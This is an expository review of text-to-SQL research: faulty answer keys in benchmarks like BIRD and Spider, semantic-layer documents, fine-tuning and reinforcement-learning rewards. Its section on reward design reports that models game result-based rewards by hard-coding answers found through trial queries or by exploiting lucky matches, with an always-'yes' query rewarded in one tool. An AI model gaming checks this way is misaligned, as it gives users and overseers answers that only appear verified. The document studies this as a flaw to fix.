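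*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) automates this kind of test. For each question, a language model selects the relevant tables and columns without seeing the reference query and fills them with invented rows, including difficult cases. A second prompt scores the data for problems such as broken links between tables or too little variety, and the model revises the data up to three times. The reference query and the tested system's query then run on the new database, and the system's answer counts as correct only if the two queries' results match on both the old and new databases.

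The table shows the results for some of the ten systems, using databases written by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Benchmark | System | Original database only | Both databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL | 72.1% | 65.8% |
| BIRD | CSC-SQL | 71.1% | 62.0% |
| Spider | C3 | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Spider | Graphix | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| Spider 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

All five systems tested on BIRD lost between 6 and 9 points, but their ranking stayed the same. On Spider, Graphix overtook C3. The test probably still passes some wrong queries that match by chance, because the reference query returned nothing from the new database on 18% of the BIRD questions, and a wrong query that also returns nothing counts as correct.

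Not all the lost points are model errors, because answers are still graded against a reference query that can itself be wrong. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical solver, rather than invented plausible data, to search for any small database on which the model's query and the reference query give different results. This lowered the reported accuracy of ten systems on BIRD by 11.3% to 14.2%, but when the queries differed, the reference was often the wrong one.

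One of their examples asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude the results '-' and '+-', but its filter is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the second part as false, so the filter excludes only '-'. On BIRD's data, this query and a correct one return the same birthday. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from the reference query, so the stricter test fails them all, even though the reference query is wrong.

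### What a measured 70% can mean

To illustrate how far faulty keys can distort a score, suppose a model passes 70 of 100 questions and 20 of the keys return a wrong result.

- At best, the model answered all 20 of those questions correctly and failed them because of the keys. Its true accuracy is then 70 + 20 = 90%.
- At worst, it passed all 20 by making the same mistakes as the annotators. Its true accuracy is then 70 − 20 = 50%.

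If a model's measured accuracy is m and a share f of the answer keys is faulty, its true accuracy lies between m − f and m + f, provided both bounds are between 0 and 100%.

| Share of keys with a wrong result | True accuracy behind a measured 70% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% to 80% |
| 20% | 50% to 90% |
| 30% | 40% to 100% |

The extremes of the ranges in the table are unlikely. In the audit of 100 questions, full correction changed the systems' scores by between −4 and +19 points. If that range applied here, the true accuracy would be between 66% and 89%. The calculation also assumes that every pass on a sound key comes from a correct query. If 5 of the 70 passes were luck, both ends of each range would fall by 5 points.

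### Comparisons on the same questions

An error rate from BIRD or Spider 2.0 is therefore a poor measure of how often a model's queries are wrong. Comparing two systems on the same questions is safer, because both are graded against the same faulty keys and part of the distortion cancels out. It cancels fully only if the keys affect both systems equally. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) warns that models trained on faulty examples may learn to repeat the errors, which would give them an advantage under a faulty key.

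Zhou and colleagues estimate that faulty keys alone could account for a gap of up to 5.09 points between two systems on BIRD's development set. Moore and colleagues found a change of less than one point when models saw their earlier queries, which is too small to be evidence of an effect in either direction. GPT-4's gain of almost 20 points with TA-SQL, when given no evidence sentences, is well above 5.09 points, though there are other doubts about that comparison.

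GPT-4's gain of 20 points from the evidence sentences is also well above the threshold, but the same annotation process produced both these sentences and the answer keys. A query that follows the rule about patients' ages will match the reference query even where the rule gives the wrong age. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how the annotators read the question rather than a true fact about the data.

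This may also help explain the human score of 92.96% on BIRD's hidden test set. If a third of the test keys returned wrong results, people could reach that score only by repeating most of the annotators' mistakes. Either the evidence sentences led people to repeat them, or fewer test keys return wrong results than the audits of the development set suggest. Zhou and colleagues suspect the test set has similar faults, but its reference queries are not public, so outside researchers can't check them.

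## Adding business definitions to the prompt

Many silent errors come from facts that a company's analysts know but its database doesn't contain. The company can write these facts down and add them to the prompt. The reported gains in experiments range from 3 to 70 percentage points, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

### What a schema leaves out

A schema lists tables, columns and links, but it doesn't show how people at the company use them. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Michael Rumiantsau and Ivan Fokeev give examples from a retail database with 25 tables:

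- Which table to use. One table covers sales through every channel and another only online sales. By convention, "sales" without further detail means online sales.
- How to calculate a measure. The return rate is the quantity returned divided by the quantity sold, both from the online sales table.
- How the database codes its values. A promotion key of 1 means "no discount", and the column IsWorkDay contains the words "WorkDay" and "WeekEnd" instead of true and false.
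- What a time expression refers to. The data ends on 31 December 2009, so "last quarter" means the last quarter of 2009. A model that counts back from today's date gets no rows.

A description of such conventions is called a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines it as a formally specified mapping between business concepts and the physical schema. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also use the term for a plain-language document that explains the conventions.

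### One question with and without a note

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples also has a table called stock_log:

| day | product | quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Dec | desk | 10 |
| 29 Dec | lamp | 40 |
| 30 Dec | desk | 9 |
| 30 Dec | lamp | 38 |
| 31 Dec | desk | 9 |
| 31 Dec | lamp | 35 |

The manager asks how many items are in stock. A model that has only the schema might write:

```
SELECT SUM(quantity) FROM stock_log
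```

This returns 141. If each row recorded a change in stock, such as a delivery, the query would be correct. But the staff count everything on the shelves each evening, so it has added up three counts of the same goods. Now suppose the prompt includes a note: "stock_log has one full count per product per day. Use only the latest day." The model can then write:

```
SELECT SUM(quantity) FROM stock_log
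WHERE day = (SELECT MAX(day) FROM stock_log)
```

This returns 44, the right answer. When models had only the schema, they often made the same mistake with the retail database's inventory table. Their totals were roughly 1,000 times too high, about the number of days in three years of daily counts.

### A benchmark on retail data

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested how much such notes help, using 100 questions about the retail database, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered every question twice, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the schema and a document that an analyst had written by hand. The paper calls this a 4 KB document but gives its length as 8,969 characters, which is closer to 9 KB.

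The models wrote one query per question and couldn't explore the database or correct their mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the returned rows matched those of a reference query, allowing for harmless differences such as a percentage written as a decimal. The team dropped one question because its reference query was too heavy for the database to run.

| Model | Schema only | With the document | Right only with the document | Right only without it |
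|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 questions | 5 questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 questions | 8 questions |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 questions | 4 questions |

Because each model answered the same questions twice, the team could use a paired test, the exact McNemar test. It ignores the questions with the same outcome both times and looks only at those that changed. For Opus, 27 questions changed. If the document made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like 27 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 is

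$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{27}{k}\frac{1}{2^{27}} \approx 0.0015$$

For the other two models the probability is smaller still, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gains.

The same test found no significant difference between the models. With the document, for example, only Opus was right on 7 questions and only Sonnet on 8. Rumiantsau and Fokeev conclude that a company with a good document can choose among these models by cost and speed, and that a company without one can't compensate by buying a stronger model.

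That is reasonable for three strong models from the same period, though the team acknowledges that a 99-question test could miss a real difference of 5 points. It doesn't hold for models in general. Pillai (*GROUND*, 2026) gave four models a more elaborate semantic layer and tested them on questions about US vehicle-safety data. Claude Opus 4.8 got 97% right, and the older open model Llama 3.3 70B got 75%.

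### Who wrote the document

Two employees of Cube, a company that sells semantic-layer software, wrote the retail benchmark. They published their questions, document and results, so others can check them. The title of Cube's announcement, *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable*, overstates the systems' reliability, since they got almost a third of the answers wrong.

A more serious concern is that the document may fit the questions unusually well. The paper says the analyst "had not seen the benchmark questions in their final form", so the analyst may have seen drafts. The team admits that someone who had seen no questions might have written down less of the right knowledge. The team also deliberately included questions that depend on the database's peculiarities, which the document explains. A company's first attempt at such a document would probably help less.

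As with BIRD's evidence sentences, part of the gain may also come from showing the model which reading of each question matches the answer key. Counting sales in physical stores as "sales" is sensible, but it is scored as wrong because it doesn't match the key. In a real company, telling the model which reading to use is worthwhile, provided the staff agree on it.

The choice of judge is a smaller problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 belongs to the same family as two of the tested models, but it graded both conditions, and GPT-5.4 gained the most. The judge also saw the SQL, so it may have been more lenient with queries that resembled the reference query, as queries written with the document probably did.

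### The answers that stayed wrong

With the document, each model still got 31% or 32% of the questions wrong. The document reduced wrong answers by 35% to 43%, slightly more than BIRD's evidence sentences did with GPT-4 (about a third).

Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe three groups of remaining errors, without counting them:

- The question required a percentile, a correlation, a standard deviation or a similar statistic, which the models rarely composed correctly.
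- The reference query was very complex, and a small deviation gave the result a different shape. Some of these answers were close to correct.
- The question was ambiguous, and the model read it differently from the person who wrote the reference query.

They argue that adding more definitions to the document would fix all three. They didn't test this, and it seems doubtful for the statistics. A percentile means the same thing at every company, so when a model gets one wrong, the problem is how it writes the query rather than a missing business definition. A ready-made formula in the document might still help, but the analyst would have to anticipate every statistic someone might ask for.

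Extending a document until a test comes out right can also tie it to one model. The database company MotherDuck tried this on DABStep, a benchmark of data analysis questions. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports a score of 100% on 445 questions, after excluding five with faulty answer keys. But the text that achieved this had become a description of how one model reads the data. A company that tunes its definitions this closely may have to revise them when it changes models.

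### BIRD's hints

BIRD's evidence sentences apply the same idea on a smaller scale, with one hint for each question instead of one document for all of them. Li and colleagues sorted the hints into four kinds: formulas, synonyms, the meanings of stored values, and knowledge of a field such as banking. The table below adds weaker models to the earlier comparison of GPT-4 with people on the hidden test set. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how much the hints reduced the number of wrong answers.

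| | Right without hints | Right with hints | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 7.06% | 12.89% | 6% |
| PaLM 2 | 24.71% | 33.04% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 26.77% | 39.30% | 17% |
| Claude 2 | 34.60% | 49.02% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% | 31% |
| Human experts | 72.37% | 92.96% | 75% |

The same hints removed a larger share of errors where accuracy without them was higher. A fact in the prompt helps only if the model can turn it into a correct query. The results suggest that definitions won't make a weak model as good as a strong one, although all of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

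Software can draft the definitions that people would otherwise write from scratch. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite AskData, which generates descriptions of a database from its contents and the queries people have run on it. AskData scored 81.95% on BIRD's test set.

### A drug-safety database

The largest gain comes from *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2025), a study at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which doesn't sell semantic layers. (Rumiantsau and Fokeev wrongly attribute the study to Bayer.) It used the company's database of side-effect reports, which has more than 500 tables. The researchers took 60 questions from real users' logs and had GPT-4 write a query for each. An expert compared the results with those of hand-written queries.

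One question was about the number of follow-up letters sent to patients. The company stores these letters as attachments to a case, with "FU Attempt" in the CLASSIFICATION column, rather than in a table of their own. Experts on the database explained this and other rules in a plain-language document.

| Background text | Pass | Partial pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 5 (8.3%) | 8 | 47 |
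| Schema of 33 essential tables | 6 (10%) | 24 | 30 |
| Full schema and the document | 47 (78.3%) | 8 | 5 |

A partial pass is a query that needed at most two small edits or returned something extra, such as an unnecessary column.

A fair test of "schema alone" would give a higher figure than 8.3%. The full schema was a 290-page file, but for each question GPT-4 received only the seven passages that a retrieval system ranked most relevant, each up to 1,000 characters long. The model therefore probably lacked many of the table definitions it needed. In the retail benchmark, by contrast, every prompt contained the whole schema.

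The second row of the table partly addresses this problem. When the researchers reduced the schema to 33 tables, the share of queries that were right or nearly right rose from 22% to 50%, but only one more query passed outright. Adding the document raised that share to 92%, so its definitions seem to have mattered more than finding the right tables.

The researchers chose those 33 tables by looking at the reference queries, and the document also defines 33 essential tables. If they are the same tables, the document may have been written with the test questions in mind, and the measured gain would then be larger than a company should expect.

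Painter and colleagues also report a separate p-value for each version of the experiment. These seem to compare easy and hard questions within a version, so they don't test the effect of the document. But the paired test used on the retail data leaves little doubt that the document has an effect. Even if GPT-4 had failed all five questions it had passed before, the split would be 47 to 5, which has a less than one in a hundred million probability of occurring by chance.

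In an older, widely cited result, the company data.world found that GPT-4 answered 16.7% of questions correctly from a raw schema and 54.2% with a semantic layer, according to VentureBeat. The layer was an ontology, a formal description of the things in the data and how they relate. Rumiantsau and Fokeev add that GPT-4 wrote its queries for the ontology in a different language, SPARQL. Because both the query language and the information changed, the gain can't be credited to the definitions alone. VentureBeat notes that data.world sells such technology.

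### Definitions as advice and definitions as code

A model can misapply a definition in its prompt. Suppose the shop's document defines net revenue as gross revenue after discounts. The shop has one order of €100 with a 20% discount and another of €200 without a discount, so its net revenue is 80 + 200 = €280. A model might add up the gross revenue, €300, and subtract the average discount, 10%, which gives the wrong figure of €270.

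Companies can avoid this by writing the definition as code. Snowflake's *Overview of semantic views* gives the formula for net revenue as SUM(gross_revenue * (1 - discount)). The model then requests "net revenue by region" instead of writing the calculation itself, and the software builds the SQL from the stored formula the same way every time. If the model requests an undefined measure, the software returns an error message.

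Code guarantees the calculation, but the model can still misinterpret the question and choose the wrong measure, such as gross revenue when the manager meant net.

### Free SQL against a coded layer

dbt Labs sells software of this kind and compared it with SQL that models write freely. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used 11 questions from data.world's insurance benchmark and asked each one 20 times. Three of the questions needed joins that the semantic layer couldn't express.

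| Questions | Free SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Free SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Coded layer, Sonnet | Coded layer, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer covers | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 that it doesn't cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, with three tables added | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The two methods have similar overall scores in the third row but fail differently. Ganz and Perigaud report that when they fail, free SQL tends to return a plausible wrong number, while the coded layer tends to return an error message. For a manager, an unanswered question is usually much less harmful than a wrong figure in a report.

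They also claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data", but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 87% right on the eight questions the layer covers, and the article doesn't report whether the rest were error messages or wrong numbers. A model that picks the wrong measure would get a wrong number.

For the last row of the table, the team had a language model design three more tables that combine existing ones. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, these were made specifically for the questions the semantic layer couldn't answer, so the near-perfect scores show what the layer can do when someone has prepared it for the test. The added tables also raised free SQL scores by 20 to 25 points, more than the remaining gap between the two methods. Much of the benefit came from better-organized data, which a company can have without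 a semantic layer.

Eleven questions are also too few to rank products. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a rival product was correct on all 220 attempts, using descriptions that software generated from the database instead of definitions written by hand.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest that a coded layer could achieve at least the gains they got from their document. The dbt results show that this need not be true, because a coded layer scores zero on every question outside its definitions, while a model with a document can still attempt them. Nobody has yet tested both on the same questions with the same definitions.

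### Checking queries against the definitions

Pillai, an architect at the car-industry company Cox Automotive, tested a compromise in which the model writes SQL freely and a program then checks it against the business definitions. If the query lacks a required filter or uses a forbidden join, the model has to revise it. Pillai compared this method with simpler versions on real vehicle-safety data and invented car-dealership data. All the tests used Claude Opus 4.8.

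| What the system used | Vehicle-safety data | Dealership data |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 65% | 0% |
| Definitions of measures in the prompt | 68% | 50% |
| The same, plus further rules and automatic checks | 100% | 95% |

On the dealership data, every correct answer depended on filters such as closed orders and active dealers, which a model couldn't infer from the schema alone. On the vehicle-safety data, the definitions added only three points. One reason is that the model wasn't told that each manufacturer's analysts are allowed to see only complaints about that manufacturer's vehicles. A third of its queries returned data that the user had no right to see.

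Pillai concludes that definitions in the prompt aren't enough and that a system has to enforce them. But the version that enforced them also gave the model more information, including the approved joins and the exact access rule for each user. On the dealership data, correct answers rose from 41 to 78 out of 82, although the checks sent back only 9 queries. At least 28 of the 37 additional correct answers must have another cause, most likely the extra information. A fair test of enforcement would give both versions the same prompt and run the checks on only one.

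The checks are still useful as a guarantee. Across four models, no final query lacked a required filter or access rule, though this was almost certain because the same checks also graded the results. They offered less protection against undefined measures. Asked for the year-over-year change in complaints, Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs when it should have declined. The full version also used about five times as many tokens as the schema alone.

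### The 2024 comparison with fine-tuning

Rumiantsau had already argued for semantic layers two years earlier, at a company called Narrative BI. Rumiantsau, Vertsel and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, claimed that four measures reduce hallucination more than fine-tuning does: making the model write code before it answers, strict rules about when to decline, background information in the prompt, and a semantic layer of synonyms and rules. For the semantic layer they reported these hallucination rates:

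| Type of question | Unassisted model | Fine-tuned model | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names of measures | 10.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Synonyms for measures | 11.3% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Indirect questions | 18.4% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Calculated measures | 38.9% | 27.9% | 7.5% |
| Reasoning | 48.3% | 21.9% | 8.4% |

These figures are weak evidence. They come from private marketing data, collected from services such as Google Analytics and Salesforce, so nobody else can repeat the test. The paper also doesn't state how many questions the researchers asked or what examples they used to fine-tune the model, which matters because a model fine-tuned on a few unsuitable examples would be easy to beat.

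The three rates for indirect questions may also be wrong. The same numbers appear in another table for a different measure and type of question, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also counted unnecessary introductions and generic answers as hallucinations, though neither is necessarily false.

In the final experiment, the company's own model used all four measures and hallucinated in 1.52% of cases, compared with 16.67% for plain GPT-4o and 13.64% for plain Grok-2. These percentages match 1, 11 and 9 errors in 66 questions, so the test was probably small. It didn't include a fine-tuned model, but elsewhere in the paper, a fine-tuned model made fewer errors than the unassisted one on every type of question.

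## Fine-tuning small models to write SQL, on human and synthetic examples

Even with a document of business definitions in the prompt, models miscount rows and misread questions. A company can try to correct these errors by fine-tuning a model on questions paired with correct queries. Most researchers do this with small models, which a company can run on its own machines without sending its data elsewhere. The examples mainly teach the model how to write queries, not new facts, so they should do less damage than fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

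### One wrong operator

Suppose a college stores each enrollment as a row in a table called takes, and someone asks which students took at least two different courses. A correct query is:

```
SELECT id FROM takes
GROUP BY id
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT course_id) >= 2
```

GROUP BY collects each student's rows, and HAVING keeps the groups that meet a condition. In *SQLoom*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a question like this to show a typical error, in which the model writes the condition as COUNT(*) > 2. This requires more than two rows, so the query leaves out Ana, who has two rows because she took algebra and biology once each. It also counts rows instead of different courses, so the query includes Ben, who took only algebra but has three rows because he took it three times.

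Ordinary fine-tuning does little to single out such mistakes because it minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, summed over the tokens of the reference query, and weights every token equally.

Suppose the correct operator is ">=", but the model gives it a probability of 45% and gives ">" 55%. It then picks ">" and the query is wrong. Raising the probability of ">=" to 55% corrects the query but lowers the loss by only log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Raising the probability of the annotator's abbreviation for a table name from 45% to 55% lowers the loss by the same amount but has no effect on the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning also penalizes a correct query that differs from the reference query, just as it penalizes a wrong one.

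### The errors that ordinary fine-tuning leaves

To see which mistakes remain, Fu's team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion weights, on Spider's training questions. They then sorted the model's 211 errors on the 1,034 development questions, about one for every five.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong column | returns a course's ID when the question asks for its title |
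| Semantic error | calculates an average when the question asks for a total |
| Wrong table | looks in the enrollments instead of the students |
| Wrong order or limit | sorts from lowest to highest when the question asks for the highest |
| Other | returns a fixed value |

Wrong columns were the most common error on all but the easy questions, followed by semantic errors, which include misread questions, wrong aggregates and missing conditions. Most queries with these errors would still run, and the faulty part is typically one or a few tokens long.

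### Contrasting right queries with nearly right ones

SQLoom adds a second loss to the ordinary one. It compares a set of right outputs with a set of wrong ones that differ from them in a single place. The team builds these sets at three levels:

- Syntax. At each point in the query, a parser (a program that analyzes the grammar of SQL) lists the tokens that could legally come next. All of these count as right and all others as wrong.
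- Meaning. GPT-4 matches each phrase of the question to a piece of the reference query, such as "at least two" to ">= 2", and suggests up to three pieces that a model could confuse with it, such as "> 2".
- Logic. GPT-4 changes the question so that two parts of the query have to change together. If the question now concerns only courses with a lab section, the query needs another join, which can list a course several times. The right version therefore also counts distinct courses, while the wrong version adds the join but keeps COUNT(*).

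GPT-4 makes mistakes too, so programs check its suggestions by running the queries. A wrong query may return the right result on the original database by chance. The team therefore generates small databases designed to make the correct and wrong queries return different results, for instance by duplicating rows or adding a student with exactly two courses. They keep a pair only if the results differ on at least one database.

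This check proves that the two queries differ, but the other query is wrong only if the reference query is correct. While building the sets, the team found and corrected 378 faulty annotations in Spider. In 163 of them, the usual comparison of results had rejected a correct query. For the logic pairs, which have no human reference query, GPT-4 also turns the right version back into a question and compares it with the edited question. An error by GPT-4 can go undetected at this step.

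The loss for one contrast is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\sum_{y\in P} e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y\in P\cup N} e^{\beta r(y)}}, \qquad r(y) = \sum_{t\in M}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

- P is the set of right outputs and N the set of wrong ones.
- M is the set of positions at which the outputs differ, so the rest of the query has no influence.
- p_θ is the probability that the model gives a token, and p_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model, made after a short first round of ordinary fine-tuning. Both also depend on the question, the schema and the earlier tokens.
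- β sets how sharply the loss separates the two sets (here 0.1).

In the example, the frozen copy gives the right operator, ">=", a probability of 45% and the wrong one, ">", 55%. Before further training, r is 0 for both and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, r becomes 0.69 for ">=" and −1.70 for ">", and the loss falls to 0.58. Making the wrong operator less likely lowers the loss, however the model abbreviates table names.

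### How much the contrast contributes

SQLoom raised the model's accuracy on Spider's development questions from 62.9%, before any fine-tuning, to 88.7%. Most of that gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, so the full gain overstates the effect of the contrast. The ordinarily fine-tuned model made 211 errors on the same questions, which puts its accuracy at 80% at most.

A fairer comparison keeps the training data and replaces contrastive training with ordinary fine-tuning. This change lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points on Spider's test questions, from 89.2% to about 80.4%, and by 10.3 points on BIRD's development questions, from 73.4% to about 63.1%. The drop on BIRD exceeds the roughly 5 points that errors in the answer keys alone could explain.

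Training the model on corrections of its own mistakes matters about as much. After each stage of training, GPT-4 corrected the model's wrong queries on the training questions, and the model trained on the corrections. Leaving this step out lowered the score by 11.1 points on Spider and 17.2 on BIRD. The model also received descriptions of the tables, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked, and up to three similar solved questions about the same database. A company would have to prepare all of this for its own data.

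The developers reported these results themselves, and they trained the model on Spider's training set before testing it on Spider. The training and test sets use different databases, but the same group of students wrote the queries for both, so the model could learn their conventions. For BIRD, the developers trained a separate model on BIRD's training set.

The model's BIRD score is surprisingly high. It got 73.4% without the evidence sentences, while human experts got 72.37% without them on the hidden test set. A model with 1.7 billion weights seems unlikely to work out unstated facts about a database as well as an expert does, so some of its accuracy may come from having learned how BIRD's annotators write queries, including their mistakes. An independent test on corrected answer keys would help settle this.

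### Two and a half million synthetic examples

A simpler approach is to add far more examples. *OmniSQL* (2025) used language models to invent databases, write SQL queries of varying complexity for them, turn each query into a question, and explain step by step how to get from the question to the query. This produced 2,544,390 examples without large-scale human annotation.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SemanticAgent*, list the scores of the OmniSQL models next to those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, on which OmniSQL is based:

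| Size | BIRD development, before | BIRD development, after | Spider test, before | Spider test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 50.9% | 63.9% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| 14 billion weights | 61.5% | 64.2% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| 32 billion weights | 64.5% | 64.5% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

The training added 13 points on BIRD for the smallest model and nothing for the largest. Afterwards, all three models scored about the same. Small models therefore seem to learn from the synthetic examples what larger ones can already do, at least as measured by these two benchmarks.

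### Rewarding the right result

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a query to imitate. According to *Reward Blindness* (2026), the models Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 both use a reward that depends only on what a query returns. As in execution accuracy, the reward is 1 if the result matches that of the reference query and 0 otherwise. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this method doesn't penalize a correct query for being written differently from the reference. In GRPO, the usual training method, the model writes several queries for each question. If two out of six match, training makes those two more likely and the other four less likely. If all six match or all six fail, the scores don't show which queries are better.

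*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) reports 71.83% on BIRD's hidden test set for its model with 32 billion weights. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that a later Databricks model, trained the same way and using only BIRD's training set, reached 73.56%. The table compares smaller models using scores Fu's team collected. It leaves out Spider's development questions because the published scores on them seem to mix ordinary execution accuracy with a stricter version.

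| Model | Weights | Main method | Spider test | BIRD development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL | 7 billion | 2.5 million synthetic examples | 87.9% | 63.9% |
| SQL-R1 (with voting) | 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 88.7% | 66.6% |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| SQLoom | 1.7 billion | contrast | 89.2% | 73.4% |

On Spider, the four models are within 1.3 points of each other. The differences are larger on BIRD, although SQLoom did not use the evidence sentences that most of the other systems used. Large amounts of synthetic data and reinforcement learning can be combined, as in Arctic, whose training started from OmniSQL models. For the version with 7 billion weights, the later training added about 5 points on BIRD and 1 point on Spider.

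### How the reward pays for wrong queries

A reward based on query results has the same weakness as execution accuracy, since a wrong query can return the right result by luck. Such a match only distorts the score in a benchmark, but in training it makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives an example from an invented shop. Asked how many different customers bought a grocery product in 2025, the paper's model counted orders instead of customers. Each buyer in the database had placed exactly one such order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. On a copy of the database in which two customers had placed five orders between them, the correct answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

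To measure how common this is, the researchers wrote 1,814 queries with realistic bugs for questions about such shops. A strict comparison of results on one database gave the full reward to 29.5% of them. A looser comparison, which ignores duplicate rows as BIRD's does, rewarded 37.5%, including all 203 queries that lacked a necessary DISTINCT. *DualSQL* (2026) makes the same criticism of the usual comparison, and adds that the comparison rejects correct answers whose columns are in a different order.

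A model can also exploit the reward by running trial queries to find the answer and then writing it into the final query as a fixed value. Rai and colleagues constructed 2,839 queries of this kind, and 54.1% of them received the reward. In AgentTune, a publicly available training tool, a query that always returned "yes" received the same reward as one that computed the answer, on all 314 questions whose answer was yes. The developers have since fixed this.

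The proposed remedy is to run each query on a few hidden copies of the database with small changes, such as an extra order or a refund. Requiring a match on every copy meant that 16.8% of the buggy queries and 1.9% of the tricks were rewarded, and none of the 2,847 correct queries were rejected. But training with a stricter reward did not lead to a better model. The researchers trained a model with 3.35 billion weights three times with the ordinary reward and three times with one proportional to the share of copies matched. On new shop questions, accuracy was 8.4% with the stricter reward and 11.7% with the ordinary one. On Spider, scored on several databases, it was 29.3% with the stricter reward and 27.8% with the ordinary one.

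Neither difference is reliable, because in each case one of the three runs went the other way. The researchers suggest that the two rewards were too similar to affect the results, since they gave different scores to only 5% to 7% of the queries the model wrote during training. A stricter reward may matter more when lucky matches are common. The experiment was also small, with 60 training steps on invented databases that all had the same schema.

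### Twenty-five hundred checked examples

Faulty reference queries distort the reward even more directly. If the reference query counts each card once per translation, as it does for BIRD's question about French cards, training rewards the model for making the same mistake and penalizes it for writing the correct query.

In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, experts checked 2,500 examples drawn at random from BIRD's training set. They corrected something in 61% of the examples and changed the query in 52%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. The model was 11% to 16% more accurate on four tests when trained on the corrected set of 2,500 than when trained on BIRD's original training set, which is almost four times as large.

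This is good evidence that correct examples can help more than additional ones. However, members of the team had helped to correct two of the four tests, so the training data and these answer keys may share conventions that have little to do with correctness. The gains on the other two tests, both from Spider 2.0, were 12% and 14%, which makes this less of a concern. The model is also far larger than the others in this section, and a small model may benefit more from additional examples.

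The team also found that rewards based on results had an average false positive rate of 32.8%. They added a check that the model's query is equivalent to the reference query, and a reward for using BIRD's evidence sentences. With both, an even stronger open model, Kimi-K2.6, scored 93.8% on the fully corrected questions, slightly above the human score of 92.96% on the hidden test set. Together, the two changes added about 3 or 4 points. This is more encouraging for stricter rewards than the experiment by Rai and colleagues, although part of the gain may come from the evidence reward.

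### Filters nobody asked for

A set of training examples can teach a model a bad habit even if each example is correct. *FALCON* (Lee, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) used small open models to generate complex training examples cheaply. A model first wrote a query for an existing database. The prompt either set a target number of SQL keywords, based on the counts in BIRD's queries, or described an imaginary user, such as a travel blogger researching storms. The model then wrote four possible questions for the query, and a model given another prompt chose the best one. Filters removed pairs in which the question and query didn't match. Human graders scored the remaining examples above 0.9 out of 1 for query quality, question quality and the match between the two.

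The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Adobe, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 5,500 of these examples and tested it on Spider. They then examined 100 of its answers that the scoring had marked wrong:

| Type of answer | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable variant | 33 | returns the top scorer's number of goals as well as the name |
| Unrequested filter | 20 | keeps only active employees when the question asks for all of them |
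| Too much or too little returned | 18 | returns five rows when the question implies all |
| Wrong table or column | 10 | returns bonuses instead of salaries |
| Missed negation | 4 | lists the winners when the question asks who did not win |
| Faulty join | 4 | joins a table to itself without need |
| Two conditions on one row | 4 | looks for a single flight that left from both Florida and New York |
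| Fixed number instead of a calculation | 4 | writes rating > 4 for "higher than average" |
| Misread question | 3 | lists the orders instead of counting them |

Unrequested filters were the most common real error, accounting for 20 of 67. They are hard to notice because they are silent. If the department has 40 employees and 36 are active, the query returns only the 36 active ones, and the list looks complete.

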